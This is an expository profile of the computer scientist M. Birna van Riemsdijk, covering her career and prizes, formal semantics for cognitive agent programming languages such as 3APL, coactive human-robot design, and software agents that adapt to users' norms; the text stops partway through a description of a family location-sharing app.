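# M. Birna van Riemsdijk: a career from agent programming to intimate computing

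## Who is Birna van Riemsdijk, and what posts and honours make up the career?

M. Birna van Riemsdijk is a Dutch computer scientist who works on software that supports people in their daily lives. Since 2019 van Riemsdijk has been associate professor of Intimate Computing in the Human-Media Interaction group at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. "Intimate computing" is van Riemsdijk's own term for computing that is closely involved in a person's life and takes human vulnerability as its starting point. Van Riemsdijk began by working on the mathematics of programming languages.

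### From Utrecht to Twente

Van Riemsdijk studied computer science at Utrecht University from 1997 to 2002, graduated cum laude, and then spent four years in a doctoral post at the university's Institute of Information and Computing Sciences. The thesis, *Cognitive Agent Programming* (2006), concerns programming languages for software agents, which are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of goals. John-Jules Meyer supervised it with Frank de Boer and Mehdi Dastani. The reading committee included Michael Fisher and Koen Hindriks, two designers of agent programming languages. Nine years later, both co-wrote a paper with van Riemsdijk on a later research subject, agents that adapt to people's norms.

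Van Riemsdijk then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich. In 2008 TU Delft appointed van Riemsdijk assistant professor, a post that lasted eleven years and was in the university's Interactive Intelligence group by 2015. The research at Delft turned towards people's norms and values, supported by a Vidi, a personal grant from the Dutch research council NWO. In 2014 the magazine *Viva* nominated van Riemsdijk for one of its annual awards for women, in the category for experts with a strong presence in online media. None of the four nominees from Delft won, according to *Four TU Delft professors nominated for VIVA400 Award* (2014) in the university's newspaper, Delta.

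Van Riemsdijk moved to Twente as an associate professor in 2019 and continued to work with Delft. TU Delft's *Publications* page lists papers from 2020 and 2021 that van Riemsdijk wrote with Ilir Kola, Myrthe Tielman and Catholijn Jonker, including one on predicting which social situations a personal assistant program should prioritise. Van Riemsdijk's teaching at Twente for 2026–27 includes human-robot collaboration and a practical course in AI and machine learning.

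Alongside these posts, van Riemsdijk was an elected board member of IFAAMAS, the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, from 2012 to 2018. The foundation oversees AAMAS, the field's main annual conference, and publishes its proceedings, which include several of van Riemsdijk's papers, the first from 2003. From 2015 to 2021 van Riemsdijk also served on the board of 4TU.NIRICT, which brings together the computing research of the four Dutch universities of technology. During that term van Riemsdijk moved from Delft to Twente, both member universities. Van Riemsdijk also sits on the editorial board of the *Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (JAAMAS), whose members help the editors judge which papers to publish.

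### The Netherlands Prize for ICT Research

The University of Twente lists one distinction besides the Vidi grant, the Netherlands Prize for ICT Research. The prize has existed since 2011 and goes to a computing researcher for innovative work or a scientific breakthrough. The winner receives a sculpture and 50,000 euros to spend freely on research. Three organisations back the prize: the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities (KHMW), a learned society founded in 1752; NWO; and IPN, the platform through which Dutch computing institutes coordinate their work and speak to government and industry.

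This prize is for researchers in the earlier part of their careers. The upper age limit was 40 when TU Delft (2015) announced the 2016 winner. According to VU Amsterdam's *KHMV/IPN/NWO Nederlandse Prijs voor ICT-onderzoek 2016*, each Dutch research organisation in the field put forward its own candidates, and a committee of experts chose among them. Under the current rules, set out in KHMW's *Nederlandse Prijs voor ICT-onderzoek 2026*, candidates may now be at most fifteen years past their doctorate, with allowances for career breaks. At least two professors or other experts must sign a nomination, a KHMW committee advises, and the society's board decides.

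IPN's *I/O Magazine* (2015) described the winning research in a profile of van Riemsdijk, but gave no verdict from the jury. The profile opens with the motto that software should adapt to people, not the other way round. It traces the research to a 2013 article in which van Riemsdijk first set out how one might think about "norm compliance", meaning software that keeps to its users' norms. IPN, one of the prize's organisers, credited that article with laying the foundation of a new field of research. The credit is generous, since philosophers had studied norms with formal tools at least since G. H. von Wright's 1951 paper on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The newer idea seems to have been that individual users should supply the norms and that the software should work out for itself whether it can satisfy them all.

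Van Riemsdijk planned to spend the prize money on joint research in computing and ethics, to map the moral questions that such software raises. Money without conditions is scarce in Dutch science, and other winners have valued the prize for that reason. In IPN's *ICT Prize winners*, recollections from 2025, the first winner, Bettina Speckmann, describes how the money let her immediately start projects that would otherwise have waited months or years for funding.

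Sources differ on the year of van Riemsdijk's prize. KHMW and the University of Twente give 2014, and KHMW lists no winner for 2015. IPN lists van Riemsdijk under 2015 and nobody under 2014, and it repeats the 2015 date in *Dutch Prize for ICT research 2026 awarded to dr. Robbert Krebbers* (2026). The magazine profile from April 2015 calls the award the 2014 prize in its headline, but places the presentation at ICT.OPEN2015, a national computing conference. The ceremony had evidently moved from autumn to spring. Marieke Huisman received the 2013 prize in Haarlem on 31 October 2013, as Computable reported, whereas Alexandru Iosup's 2016 prize became public in December 2015 and was to be presented the following March. Such a move could easily leave a gap in the numbering, which the two lists put in different years. So 2014 is probably the year in the prize's title and 2015 the year van Riemsdijk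 received it.

### Agents, beliefs, goals and plans

Suppose someone has to take a tablet every morning with breakfast. An alarm set for eight o'clock rings at eight, whatever the person has already done. A software agent with the same job would keep track of the situation and act accordingly. It might stay silent if the person has already reported taking the tablet, or try again later if the person is on the telephone. This agent fits the definition the thesis starts from, in which the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings describes an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act there flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives.

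At Utrecht, van Riemsdijk studied cognitive agents, whose beliefs and goals a programmer writes out line by line. This sets them apart from the many agents today that run on large language models.

The vocabulary comes from philosophy. Daniel Dennett argued that we can predict a rational agent's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming it will pursue its desires in the light of its beliefs. Michael Bratman held that this account leaves out intention, which he considered essential. People have many desires, some of which conflict, and cannot weigh them all afresh at every moment. So they settle on a compatible few and stick to those unless a significant problem turns up. Any new intention then has to fit with the existing ones. A person who has settled on taking the tablet at breakfast does not keep reconsidering the decision, and turns down an early appointment that would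 leave no time for breakfast.

Researchers call this the BDI account, for belief, desire and intention. They first used it to explain rational behaviour, and in 1993 Yoav Shoham proposed using such notions to program such behaviour. Van Riemsdijk prefers the term "cognitive agent programming" to "BDI programming", on the grounds that the languages also use related notions such as goals and plans, and that their exact relation to Bratman's theory is generally unclear.

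In the small language that opens the thesis, an agent's beliefs are a set of logical statements that the program currently treats as true. Its goals are a second set of statements, which describe situations it should bring about. A plan is a sequence of actions. The programmer writes rules that connect the three, of the form "given this goal and this belief, the agent may adopt this plan". For the reminder, a rule could let the agent adopt the plan "send a message" if "tablet taken" is a goal and "it is past eight" is a belief.

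### What a formal semantics is for

A formal semantics uses mathematics, rather than the ordinary prose of a reference manual, to define what the parts of a programming language do, so that the definition can be read only one way. Van Riemsdijk's version represents an agent's state as a triple ⟨σ, γ, π⟩, where σ is the set of beliefs, γ the set of goals and π the current plan. Each step of the program turns one triple into the next. The reminder starts with an empty plan. Applying the rule adds "send a message" to the plan, and carrying out that action removes it and updates the beliefs.

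This precision helps even with simple phrases such as "has a goal". In the thesis, an agent has the goal φ when φ follows from its goals but not from its beliefs (γ ⊨ φ and σ ⊭ φ). Once "tablet taken" is among the reminder's beliefs, it no longer counts as a goal, so the rule no longer applies and the reminder doesn't send a second message.

Negation needs the same care. "The agent does not believe that the tablet has been taken" is true whenever the agent's beliefs do not imply that it has, while "The agent believes that the tablet has not been taken" is true only when those beliefs imply that it has not. A programmer who confuses the two could produce a reminder that prompts someone to take a second dose only because the program has no information about the first.

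A subtler case is a tablet that must be taken with food. An agent with two separate goals, "the person is eating" and "the person is taking the tablet", may achieve them at different times, with toast at eight and the tablet at noon. An agent with the single goal "the person is eating and taking the tablet" has to achieve both at once. The agents differ in when the program may drop a goal, but not in which statements count as goals, because both sets of goals have the same implications.

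Van Riemsdijk gives further reasons for the method. Many agent languages existed by 2006, and without exact definitions nobody could tell whether two constructs that looked different really were different. It is also impossible to prove that a program meets its specification without first defining what the program does. A common view in the field was that formal work was theory, while languages built on Java were the practical ones. Van Riemsdijk replied that a formal definition helps designers find the essence of a language and make it simpler, and that programmers are more likely to adopt a simple language. The thesis supports this prediction about programmers only by argument.

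"Simplicity is my holy grail," the preface begins, but that simplicity limits what the small language can represent. A fixed function determines how each action changes the agent's beliefs, and the formal semantics leaves out the agent's interaction with its environment. A programmer could therefore write a reminder that records the tablet as taken as soon as it sends the message, whether or not the person takes it. Van Riemsdijk made such omissions deliberately to study goals and plans in isolation, and defended the approach by citing the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's principle of the "separation of concerns".

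### Norms and values

An accurate reminder can still be unwelcome. It may go off during a meeting, or report a missed dose to a relative the user would rather not involve. Van Riemsdijk's later work describes such problems in terms of norms and values. A norm is a rule about how someone should behave in a given situation, such as "make no sound during meetings" or "tell my daughter if I miss two doses in a row". A value is something a person finds important, such as privacy, safety or independence. One can check whether software has complied with a norm, but a value is more general. It gives the reason for the norm and may call for different behaviour when the situation changes.

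IPN's profile gives an example of how an app can follow its rule without helping anyone. Some apps warn a relative when a person with Alzheimer's disease leaves a set area. A daughter, say, receives a message whenever her mother is more than a kilometre from home. The rule is meant to keep the mother safe, but if she is out shopping with her husband, she is in no danger and the message invades the couple's privacy unnecessarily.

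Van Riemsdijk proposed letting each person involved enter their own norms. The software would then detect when it could not satisfy them all and look for a course of action that would, consulting the users if necessary.

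## What did the work at Utrecht and Munich contribute to agent programming?

Van Riemsdijk studied conflicting demands on software well before the work on norms. Conflicts among an agent's own goals are a main subject of the doctoral thesis, which van Riemsdijk defended at Utrecht on 25 October 2006. The thesis builds largely on 3APL, a programming language for cognitive agents that Koen Hindriks and colleagues published in 1999. A 3APL programmer writes an agent's beliefs, its plans and the rules for changing those plans, and later versions added a separate store of goals.

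3APL had a formal semantics from the start, but some of its constructs caused problems. A goal inside a plan worked like a procedure call, so nothing checked whether the agent had achieved it. The rules for changing plans made it hard to prove anything about a program. Once goals were stored separately, a single contradiction among them could make every statement a goal.

*A Programming Language for Cognitive Agents* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2004) presented a goal-directed version of 3APL. Its co-authors included two of van Riemsdijk's supervisors, Mehdi Dastani and John-Jules Meyer. In the preface to the thesis, van Riemsdijk thanks Dastani for always asking why a particular approach was the right one, Frank de Boer for technical knowledge and insight, and Meyer for advice on anything from technical matters to life after the thesis.

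### Goals as procedures and goals as states

One example in the thesis is an agent that plans to take the bus into town and then buy a birthday cake. "Buy a cake" can name a procedure, such as going to a certain shop and paying. In that case the agent carries out the steps and moves on, even if the shop has sold out. "Buy a cake" can also describe a state, "we have a cake", which the agent must bring about before it continues, so if the shop has sold out, it tries another. Researchers call the procedure a procedural goal and the state a declarative goal. In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues treat them as two aspects of the same goal, which consists of a description of the state sought and a set of plans for reaching it.

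The designers of 3APL chose the procedural reading. When a plan reaches the name p, a rule p ⇒ π replaces p with the plan π. Once π has finished, the agent continues with whatever came after p. Hindriks and colleagues remarked that one could still read p as a desired state, as long as the plans for p brought p about. A programmer can seldom count on that in a changing environment.

Van Riemsdijk first defined a small language with the statement achieve(p). If the agent believes p, it deletes the statement and continues. If not, it puts a plan for p in front of the statement and leaves the statement where it is, so that it has to check again when the plan has finished. Van Riemsdijk then showed that 3APL needs no new construct to get the same effect. The programmer only has to write each rule in this form:

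p ⇒ ((¬p? ; π ; p) + p?)

The question marks stand for tests of the agent's beliefs, and the plus sign for a choice between two branches. If the agent believes it has a cake, only the branch "p?" can run, and the agent moves on. Otherwise, only the other branch can run, and the agent carries out π and then reaches p again, which repeats the test. Van Riemsdijk proved that the translated program matches the original, apart from some bookkeeping steps, provided every goal has at least one rule. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge did something similar for AgentSpeak, another agent language, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, but van Riemsdijk points out that they gave no formal proof that the resulting agents behave as specified.

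If the plan achieve(p) finishes, the agent is guaranteed to believe p, but that belief may be wrong. The plan may also never finish. If every way of finding a cake fails, the agent keeps trying or gets stuck, because the definition doesn't let it give up.

### Goals that conflict

Unlike the language with achieve(p), the first language in the thesis keeps an agent's goals in a set outside any plan. Whatever follows from that set is a goal unless the agent already believes it. This definition fails when goals conflict, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. An agent that wants both to take the bus and not to take it would have every goal it did not believe achieved, including impossible ones. Two influential logics of BDI agents, Cohen and Levesque's and Rao and Georgeff's, avoided the problem by requiring an agent's goals to be consistent. Van Riemsdijk agreed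 with Hindriks that conflicting goals are natural, since an agent can pursue them at different times.

Hindriks had proposed that a statement is a goal only if it follows from a single member of the agent's set of goals. This excludes contradictions, but also harmless combinations. An agent that wants milk and wants bread would not have the goal of having both, so it would never select a plan for buying both in one trip. Van Riemsdijk instead counted a statement as a goal if it follows from some consistent subset of the goals. The agent can then have the goal of having both milk and bread, but not the goal of both taking the bus and not taking it. Using results by the philosopher John Horty, van Riemsdijk noted that her definition is equivalent to one that Bas van Fraassen had proposed in 1973 for conflicting obligations.

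Many goals depend on circumstances. To handle these, van Riemsdijk used default logic, a logic for conclusions that hold unless something contradicts them. A default rule φ : ψ / χ means "if φ is established, and nothing established contradicts ψ, conclude χ".

Suppose an agent believes that it is raining and wants to be on time. One of its rules allows it to adopt the goal of taking the bus when it rains. Another allows it to adopt the goal of not taking the bus, perhaps in order to take a taxi, when it wants to be on time. As defaults, with ⊤ for "always true", the agent has:

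- ⊤ : on time / on time
- ⊤ : bus / bus
- on time : not bus / not bus

The agent already believes that it is raining, so the bus rule has no condition left to meet. If the agent applies the bus rule, its goals are "on time" and "bus", which block the last rule because its conclusion would contradict them. If it applies the last rule instead, its goals are "on time" and "not bus", which block the bus rule. Each of these sets is an extension, a consistent set to which the rules can add nothing more. Van Riemsdijk evaluates an agent's goals within one extension at a time, so the agent can choose to pursue either goal about the bus but never has the goal of doing both.

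The same method can separate goals that are logically consistent but should not go together. A thirsty agent may adopt the goal of having coffee if it does not have the goal of having tea, and vice versa. This gives one extension with coffee and another with tea. In van Riemsdijk's first version, however, an agent that had started to make coffee was still thirsty, so it could switch to the tea extension and make tea as well. The fix was to treat the goals the agent is already working on as facts in every extension. Once the agent has committed to coffee, the rule for tea no longer applies.

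The definitions also allow an agent to adopt the goal of reaching a waypoint without committing to the destination beyond it, even when the destination is its only reason for going to the waypoint. The thesis does not address how much computation the method requires, which matters for a program that must work out extensions before it can choose a plan. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Meyer later covered the subject in a thirty-page journal article, *Goals in Conflict* (2009), and years afterwards van Riemsdijk returned to default logic to model the users of support software.

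Even compatible goals can have plans that clash, for example when both need the same car. In *Plan Generation and Plan Execution in Agent Programming*, Van Riemsdijk and Dastani applied the idea of extensions to plans. Their agent works out its plans in full before it acts, and keeps a set of them only if they do not clash. 3APL-style agents fill in the details as they go, which makes clashes harder to predict. Van Riemsdijk and Dastani set out to prove that for every complete plan made in advance, an agent that fills in the details later has a plan with the same effect on its beliefs. Planning ahead in this way rules out some behaviour but adds none. The programmer still has to specify which plans clash.

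### Why plan revision makes proofs difficult

A plan revision rule lets an agent replace the beginning of its current plan. In another of the thesis's examples, an agent stacking blocks plans to move block A onto block B, but cannot move A because block C is on top of it. A plan revision rule changes the plan to "move C to the floor; move A onto B".

Trouble starts when a rule replaces several actions at once. The semantics of a language is compositional if one can compute the meaning of a whole program from the meanings of its parts. Take the meaning of a plan π to be O(π)(σ), the set of belief states in which π can end if it starts from the beliefs σ. In an ordinary programming language, the meaning of two steps in a row is then:

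O(π₁ ; π₂)(σ) = O(π₂)(O(π₁)(σ))

In words, run π₁ and then run π₂ from wherever π₁ ended.

Suppose that action a adds the belief p, action b adds q and action c adds r. An agent that starts with no beliefs and carries out "a; b" ends up believing p and q. If the agent has a rule that replaces "a; b" with "c", it may instead end up believing only r. The formula does not predict this second outcome, because the rule applies to neither a nor b alone, so r never appears in the results of carrying them out separately.

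Proofs about programs normally depend on the formula. To prove that "a; b" leads to a state in which p and q hold, one would show that a leads to p and that b, starting from p, leads to p and q. Both steps are correct here, but the conclusion is false because the agent may have replaced the whole sequence with c. One can therefore no longer prove a property of a long plan by dividing it into short pieces and checking each separately.

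### Logic, restrictions and their costs

One remedy keeps the rules and changes the method of proof. Dynamic logic deals with statements of the form [π]φ, which means "φ holds after every complete run of π". Van Riemsdijk developed a version for plan revision with sound and complete axioms, which prove all the true statements of the logic and no false ones. The drawback is that anyone who wants to prove something has to learn a specialised system. Van Riemsdijk acknowledged this indirectly by arguing that a compositional variant of 3APL would be more likely to allow a standard proof system that is easy to use.

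That variant restricts the rules. The difficult cases are those in which the result of one rule joins up with the actions that follow it and sets off another rule. Van Riemsdijk gives the example of the plan "a₁; a₂; b₁; b₂" with two rules:

- replace "a₁; a₂" with "c₁; c₂"
- replace "c₂; b₁" with "c₃"

After applying the rule for "a₁; a₂" and carrying out c₁, the agent has the plan "c₂; b₁; b₂". The rule for "c₂; b₁" then applies and removes b₁, which was not part of the sequence the agent first replaced. What "b₁; b₂" does therefore depends on what came before it.

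The restriction forbids such overlaps. A replacement may not end with actions that begin the left-hand side of a rule, unless those actions are the whole left-hand side. In the example, the replacement "c₁; c₂" ends with c₂, which begins the left-hand side "c₂; b₁", so a program may not contain both rules.

Van Riemsdijk proved that under this restriction one can again take plans apart, though not quite as in an ordinary language. The rule that replaces "a; b" with "c" is still allowed, and the meaning of "a; b" still depends on it:

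O(a ; b)(σ) = O(b)(O(a)(σ)) ∪ O(c)(σ)

The agent either carries out a and then b, or applies the rule and carries out c. A proof has to cover both possibilities, but it can treat each of them, and the rest of a longer plan, separately. This is weaker than ordinary compositionality, but it still allows proofs in small steps.

The restriction has little effect on many programs, because it permits every rule that replaces a single action, including the rule for the blocks. But programmers lose some rules that react to longer sequences, and they have to check each new rule against all the others. The proof method was also unfinished. Van Riemsdijk gave a rule for reasoning about actions in sequence, but a complete system would also need a form of induction, because actions that a rule has replaced can reappear in the plan. Van Riemsdijk conjectured that a known induction method for recursive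 procedures would also work here, and left the question for later.

The thesis also describes a different approach, which uses a second language to program the interpreter that runs 3APL. The second language has the basic instructions "execute the next action" and "apply this rule", and its semantics is compositional, though that of 3APL itself still is not. Often an agent could either act or revise its plan, and the second language makes this otherwise hidden choice explicit. Revising whenever possible makes the agent thoughtful but passive, while favoring action makes it bold.

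### Modules, a prototype and what the thesis leaves out

In the last part of the thesis, on building larger programs, Van Riemsdijk proposed dividing an agent's program into modules according to the agent's goals. Each module contains the plans for one goal or a few related ones, and the agent hands a goal to the module that has plans for it. The birthday cake would have its own module, with plans for shops and payment. Other plans could use that module without containing those details.

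Van Riemsdijk also built a prototype of 3APL in Maude, a language in which programs consist of rules for rewriting expressions. A formal semantics of the kind used in the thesis consists of rules for turning one state of an agent into the next, so a programmer can translate it into Maude quite directly and then run it to see whether the language behaves as intended.

Van Riemsdijk lists several important issues that the thesis does not address. It does not cover sensing or how an agent keeps its beliefs accurate, because, van Riemsdijk argues, a model of the environment would work technically much like the agent's beliefs and so would add little to the theory. The thesis also leaves out advanced ways of representing beliefs, planning from scratch instead of from ready-made plans, and methods for designing agent systems in practice. It considers only single agents, a choice van Riemsdijk defended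 with the slogan "There is no multi-agent system without single agents".

### Munich and a common account of goals

At LMU Munich, van Riemsdijk continued to work on goals and, with Martin Wirsing, proposed using them to coordinate web services, which are programs that other programs call over a network. If the coordinating program represents the result it needs as well as which services to call, it can try another service when one fails.

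By then agent languages had several kinds of goal, each with its own definition. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, looked for what they had in common. They defined a goal as a set of courses of events that an agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. The effort distinguishes a goal from a specification. A thermostat may keep a room as warm as its designer specified without acting on any goal of its own.

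The authors described the kinds of goal in temporal logic, where ◇ means "at some point" and □ means "always":

| Kind of goal | What the agent wants | Formula | When the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | to bring about φ | ◇φ | when it believes φ, or believes that φ is out of reach |
| Perform | to carry out a plan π | ◇done(π) | when a plan has run successfully |
| Query | to find out whether φ is true | ◇(Bφ ∨ B¬φ) | when it believes φ or believes not-φ |
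| Reactive maintenance | to restore φ whenever it fails | □(¬φ → ◇φ) | when φ holds again, until the next failure |

All four use the same mechanism. A goal is either active or suspended, and conditions on the agent's beliefs determine when to activate, suspend or drop it. While a goal is active, the agent makes and carries out a plan for it, and if the plan ends without success, the agent makes another. For example, the reminder might have the maintenance goal of keeping a week's supply of tablets in the house. The goal stays suspended while there are enough. When the supply runs low, the goal becomes active and the agent orders more. Once the tablets arrive, the goal is suspended again.

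The framework simplifies matters by treating a perform goal as a special case of an achievement goal, in which the state to achieve is that a plan has succeeded. Achievement goals can also have a failure condition that lets the agent give up, which achieve(p) in the thesis did not allow. The programmer has to choose that condition in advance, though, and an agent with a poor one may give up too soon or never.

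The framework is weakest at maintenance. The reminder orders tablets only after the supply has fallen below a week's worth, whereas a careful person would look ahead and order sooner. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues recognised that preventing a failure takes more advanced reasoning than their simple conditions can easily express. They also left for later work how an agent should decide whether a suspended goal is compatible with the goals it is already pursuing. After van Riemsdijk moved to Delft, *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, by Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, extended the framework to richer kinds of goal, written directly as formulas of temporal logic.

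## How did the research at Delft turn to people's norms and values?

The agents in van Riemsdijk's doctoral thesis worked alone. At Delft, van Riemsdijk began to study agents that share a task with people, and later agents that have to fit in with the rules people live by. In a profile for the University of Twente, van Riemsdijk describes this as a gradual change of focus, which is consistent with the dates of the papers. Work on human-robot teamwork was under way by 2010, and papers on agents that follow unfamiliar rules and on software for families with children followed in 2013.

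### Coactive design

Coactive design is a method for designing teams of people and machines. Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) developed it with colleagues including van Riemsdijk and Catholijn Jonker at Delft. The group presented the idea at a workshop in Toronto in May 2010. In *The fundamental principle of coactive design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argued that designers should work out how the people and machines in a team could depend on each other, and let that shape how autonomous the machines are.

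Engineers more often started from autonomy. They usually measured it on a ten-level scale that goes back to a 1978 study of underwater robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) objected that "autonomy" has two meanings. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, as when a robot vacuum cleaner cleans a room. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, which the Mars rover had little of because NASA's engineers controlled it tightly. A machine that can do a whole job but acts only on a person's instructions is fully autonomous, but only in the first sense.

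The rating also depends on how one defines the task. A car that can follow an empty road but cannot handle traffic is semi-autonomous if the task is driving, and fully autonomous if the task is following an empty road. A designer therefore learns little from a position on the scale about what the person and the machine will need from each other.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned this criticism into a procedure. They distinguished hard dependencies, which a team must meet to do the job, from soft ones, which only help it do the job better. A robot that cannot lift a heavy box alone has a hard dependency on its partner, while a partner who mentions that it has started to rain is meeting a soft one. Meeting one dependency can also create another. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

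The designer lists the steps of a task and notes who could carry out each step, how reliably, and who could help. Each kind of help then leads to requirements under three headings:

- Observability: each partner can see what matters about the other's situation and activity.
- Predictability: each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does.

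IHMC used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Twenty-six teams from eight countries operated a simulated humanoid robot over a delayed connection. One task involved picking up a hose. IHMC first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. This kept failing because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator could not step in. In the final version, the operator could see each movement in advance and change, repeat or skip it. Over five runs of the task, the team used about fifty such scripts and intervened in half of them. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered every time.

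IHMC won with 52 points out of a possible 60, against 39 for the runner-up. Nobody ran the same team without the method, so the result cannot show how much of the lead was due to the method. Johnson and colleagues accepted that a creative designer could have invented the same tools without it. *A Formal Graphical Language of Interdependence in Teamwork* continued the work on interdependence in 2019.

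### Norms the programmer did not foresee

Teams also have rules, which may change after the programmers have finished. In *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2013) asked how an agent could follow norms that nobody had programmed into it. Her co-authors included Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher of the University of Liverpool, and Koen Hindriks, the designer of 3APL, who was by then at Delft.

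Their example is a rescue robot that searches a building room by room. When it joins a group, it has to report each room it has searched before moving on, so that no other robot searches it again. The next group may have a different rule, so building this one in permanently makes no sense.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues placed a separate layer on top of the agent's ordinary decision-making. It holds the norms, blocks actions that they forbid and triggers actions that they require. Giving the robot an extra goal, "report the room", would not be enough, because most agent languages don't guarantee that the robot will act on the goal before it leaves. An extra rule has a similar weakness, because the robot may apply its existing rule for moving on instead.

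The norms are formulas of temporal logic, which van Riemsdijk had already used in Munich to describe goals. The robot's norm reads:

□(searched → (report before leave))

The agent cannot check a whole future at once, so a translation procedure breaks the formula into rules about single steps. Once the robot has searched the room, it must either report or take on the marker w, for "waiting". Two rules then apply, in which ○ means "in the next step":

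- w ⇒ ○ ¬leave
- w ⇒ ○ (report ∨ w)

While the marker is in place, the robot may do other things but may not leave. Once it has reported, it may drop the marker and leave.

When every available action would break a norm, the 2013 agent stops. It complies only in the weak sense that it never takes a step that violates a norm. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues noted that an agent that never did anything would also comply in this sense. They did prove that their layer leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged when there are no norms.

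### Strong compliance

Two years later, the same four researchers returned to the problem in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015), which describes a robot in a care home. The family wants the robot to leave the patient's room as soon as they come in, and the doctor wants it to hold a device as soon as she asks. If the family arrives just as the doctor makes her request, the robot can stop and count as weakly compliant, although it has satisfied neither the family nor the doctor.

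Strong compliance rules this out. Every step of every possible run must satisfy the norms, the runs go on forever, and stopping because no permitted step remains counts as a violation. At each step the agent first looks for a permitted action that it would have chosen anyway. If there is none, it may take any other permitted action within its abilities, including waiting.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues proved that an agent can comply strongly with a set of norms exactly when none of its runs reaches a state of conflict. In such a state the agent cannot continue, because the norms require an action it cannot perform, require and forbid the same action, or, as with the robot in the care home, require two actions at once.

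The proof makes it possible to identify norms that are safe for any agent. Norms that only forbid the next action are safe, since the agent can always wait. Norms that require an action are safe if the agent can perform it whenever the norm applies and no two of them ever apply together. "Report before leaving" is also safe, because a robot that waits forever, without reporting or leaving, never breaks it. To prevent this, the language would need norms that require something to happen eventually, which the authors left out.

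The framework has other limits. The agent considers only its current state, which saves computation but means that it can run into a conflict that a planner would have foreseen. The definitions also leave out the environment and other agents, so a robot that sends its report over a broken radio link has complied even if nobody receives the message. The authors left for later the question of whether an agent that obeys its norms will still achieve its goals.

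### Socially adaptive electronic partners

van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser (2015), in *Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners*, carried the idea over to everyday life. Victor Lesser was a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They began with the kind of app in IPN's example, which puts a virtual fence around an area and alerts a relative when someone leaves it. Here the false alarm concerns a child whose other parent has come home early and taken the child along to buy groceries. The app may also spoil a birthday surprise by giving away where the child is.

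The researchers thought a developer could never add enough exceptions to cover every case, because people join and leave a family's circle, their abilities change, and what counts as unsafe depends on the neighbourhood and who someone is with. They proposed a socially adaptive electronic partner, which supports one owner but takes norms from the people around that owner. Anyone with the appropriate rights can add or change a norm while the software is running. The researchers do not say who should grant those rights, which could be the hardest thing for a family to agree on.

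Before adopting a norm, the partner should check whether it can satisfy that norm along with the ones it already has. The formal semantics was meant to help with this check. If the partner can't satisfy them all, it should say so and ask the person who set the new norm for a solution. It should anticipate violations so that people have time to act. It should also consider the value behind a norm. If the fence is there for the child's safety and a trusted adult is with the child, the partner may decide not to send the alert.

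Lesser and his co-authors cited an earlier project in which the developers of office assistants found that users could be disconcerted when an assistant behaved differently from one day to the next, even if it had learned to do better. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues suggested that a partner might learn norms that make it more convenient to use, while people might have to state the norms that affect safety.

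They named two ethical difficulties. The first is that a partner should sometimes break a norm to protect a more important value. After an accident, for example, it might release its owner's medical data to a helper who has no medical certificate. Strong compliance does not help here, because it only covers agents that keep to all their norms. The second is abuse, since a school might use the virtual fence to find out which children are skipping classes. Preventing this requires limits that users cannot override, but those limits also depend on context, so a designer can hardly fix them in advance. Letting people change the norms may also create new opportunities for abuse.

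The authors doubted that anyone would ever solve these problems completely. They pointed out that philosophers have not settled such questions even with time to reflect, so one can hardly expect software to do so under pressure.

### The Vidi project

Van Riemsdijk's Vidi grant funded this programme. NWO provided 800,000 euros for the project, called CoreSAEP (Computational Reasoning for Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners). According to the University of Twente's *Computational Reasoning for Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners*, NWO awarded the grant in 2014, but the five-year project started only in 2017 because of "unforeseen circumstances" and was to continue until December 2022. Both papers from 2015 already credit it with supporting van Riemsdijk.

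The aim was a reasoning framework that would let such partners adapt to people's varied and changing norms. The software had to be reliable, with guarantees about its behaviour, and also resilient, meaning flexible in unforeseen circumstances. These demands are hard to meet together because it is easier to give guarantees about software that does the same thing every time.

Besides van Riemsdijk and Jonker, the researchers who appear most often in TU Delft's list of the project's publications are Ilir Kola, Myrthe Tielman, Malte Kliess and Pietro Pasotti. Pasotti worked on how to represent habits, and Kliess on a temporal logic for everyday activities. Tielman looked for a way to obtain norms without people entering each one by hand. *Deriving norms from actions, values and context* (2019) describes how software can derive norms from what a user does, what the user finds important and the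 circumstances. It followed a workshop paper by Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk. Someone who values both exercise and safety might get the norm "cycle to work" on a dry day and "take the bus" on an icy one.

### Testing the idea with children

Alex Kayal, who completed the dissertation *Normative Social Applications* (2017) at Delft, led two studies of location sharing in families. The groundwork was three sessions with six parents and six of their children in a Dutch town. From what they said, the researchers identified seven values at stake, including family security, freedom, independence and friendship.

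Kayal and colleagues then built a phone app in which family members make agreements about sharing their location. A father could enter "I want Alice to share her location with me if she is at the park", or ask her not to share it at school. The format of these agreements comes from Munindar Singh's work on social commitments, in which one party commits to another to do something if a condition is met.

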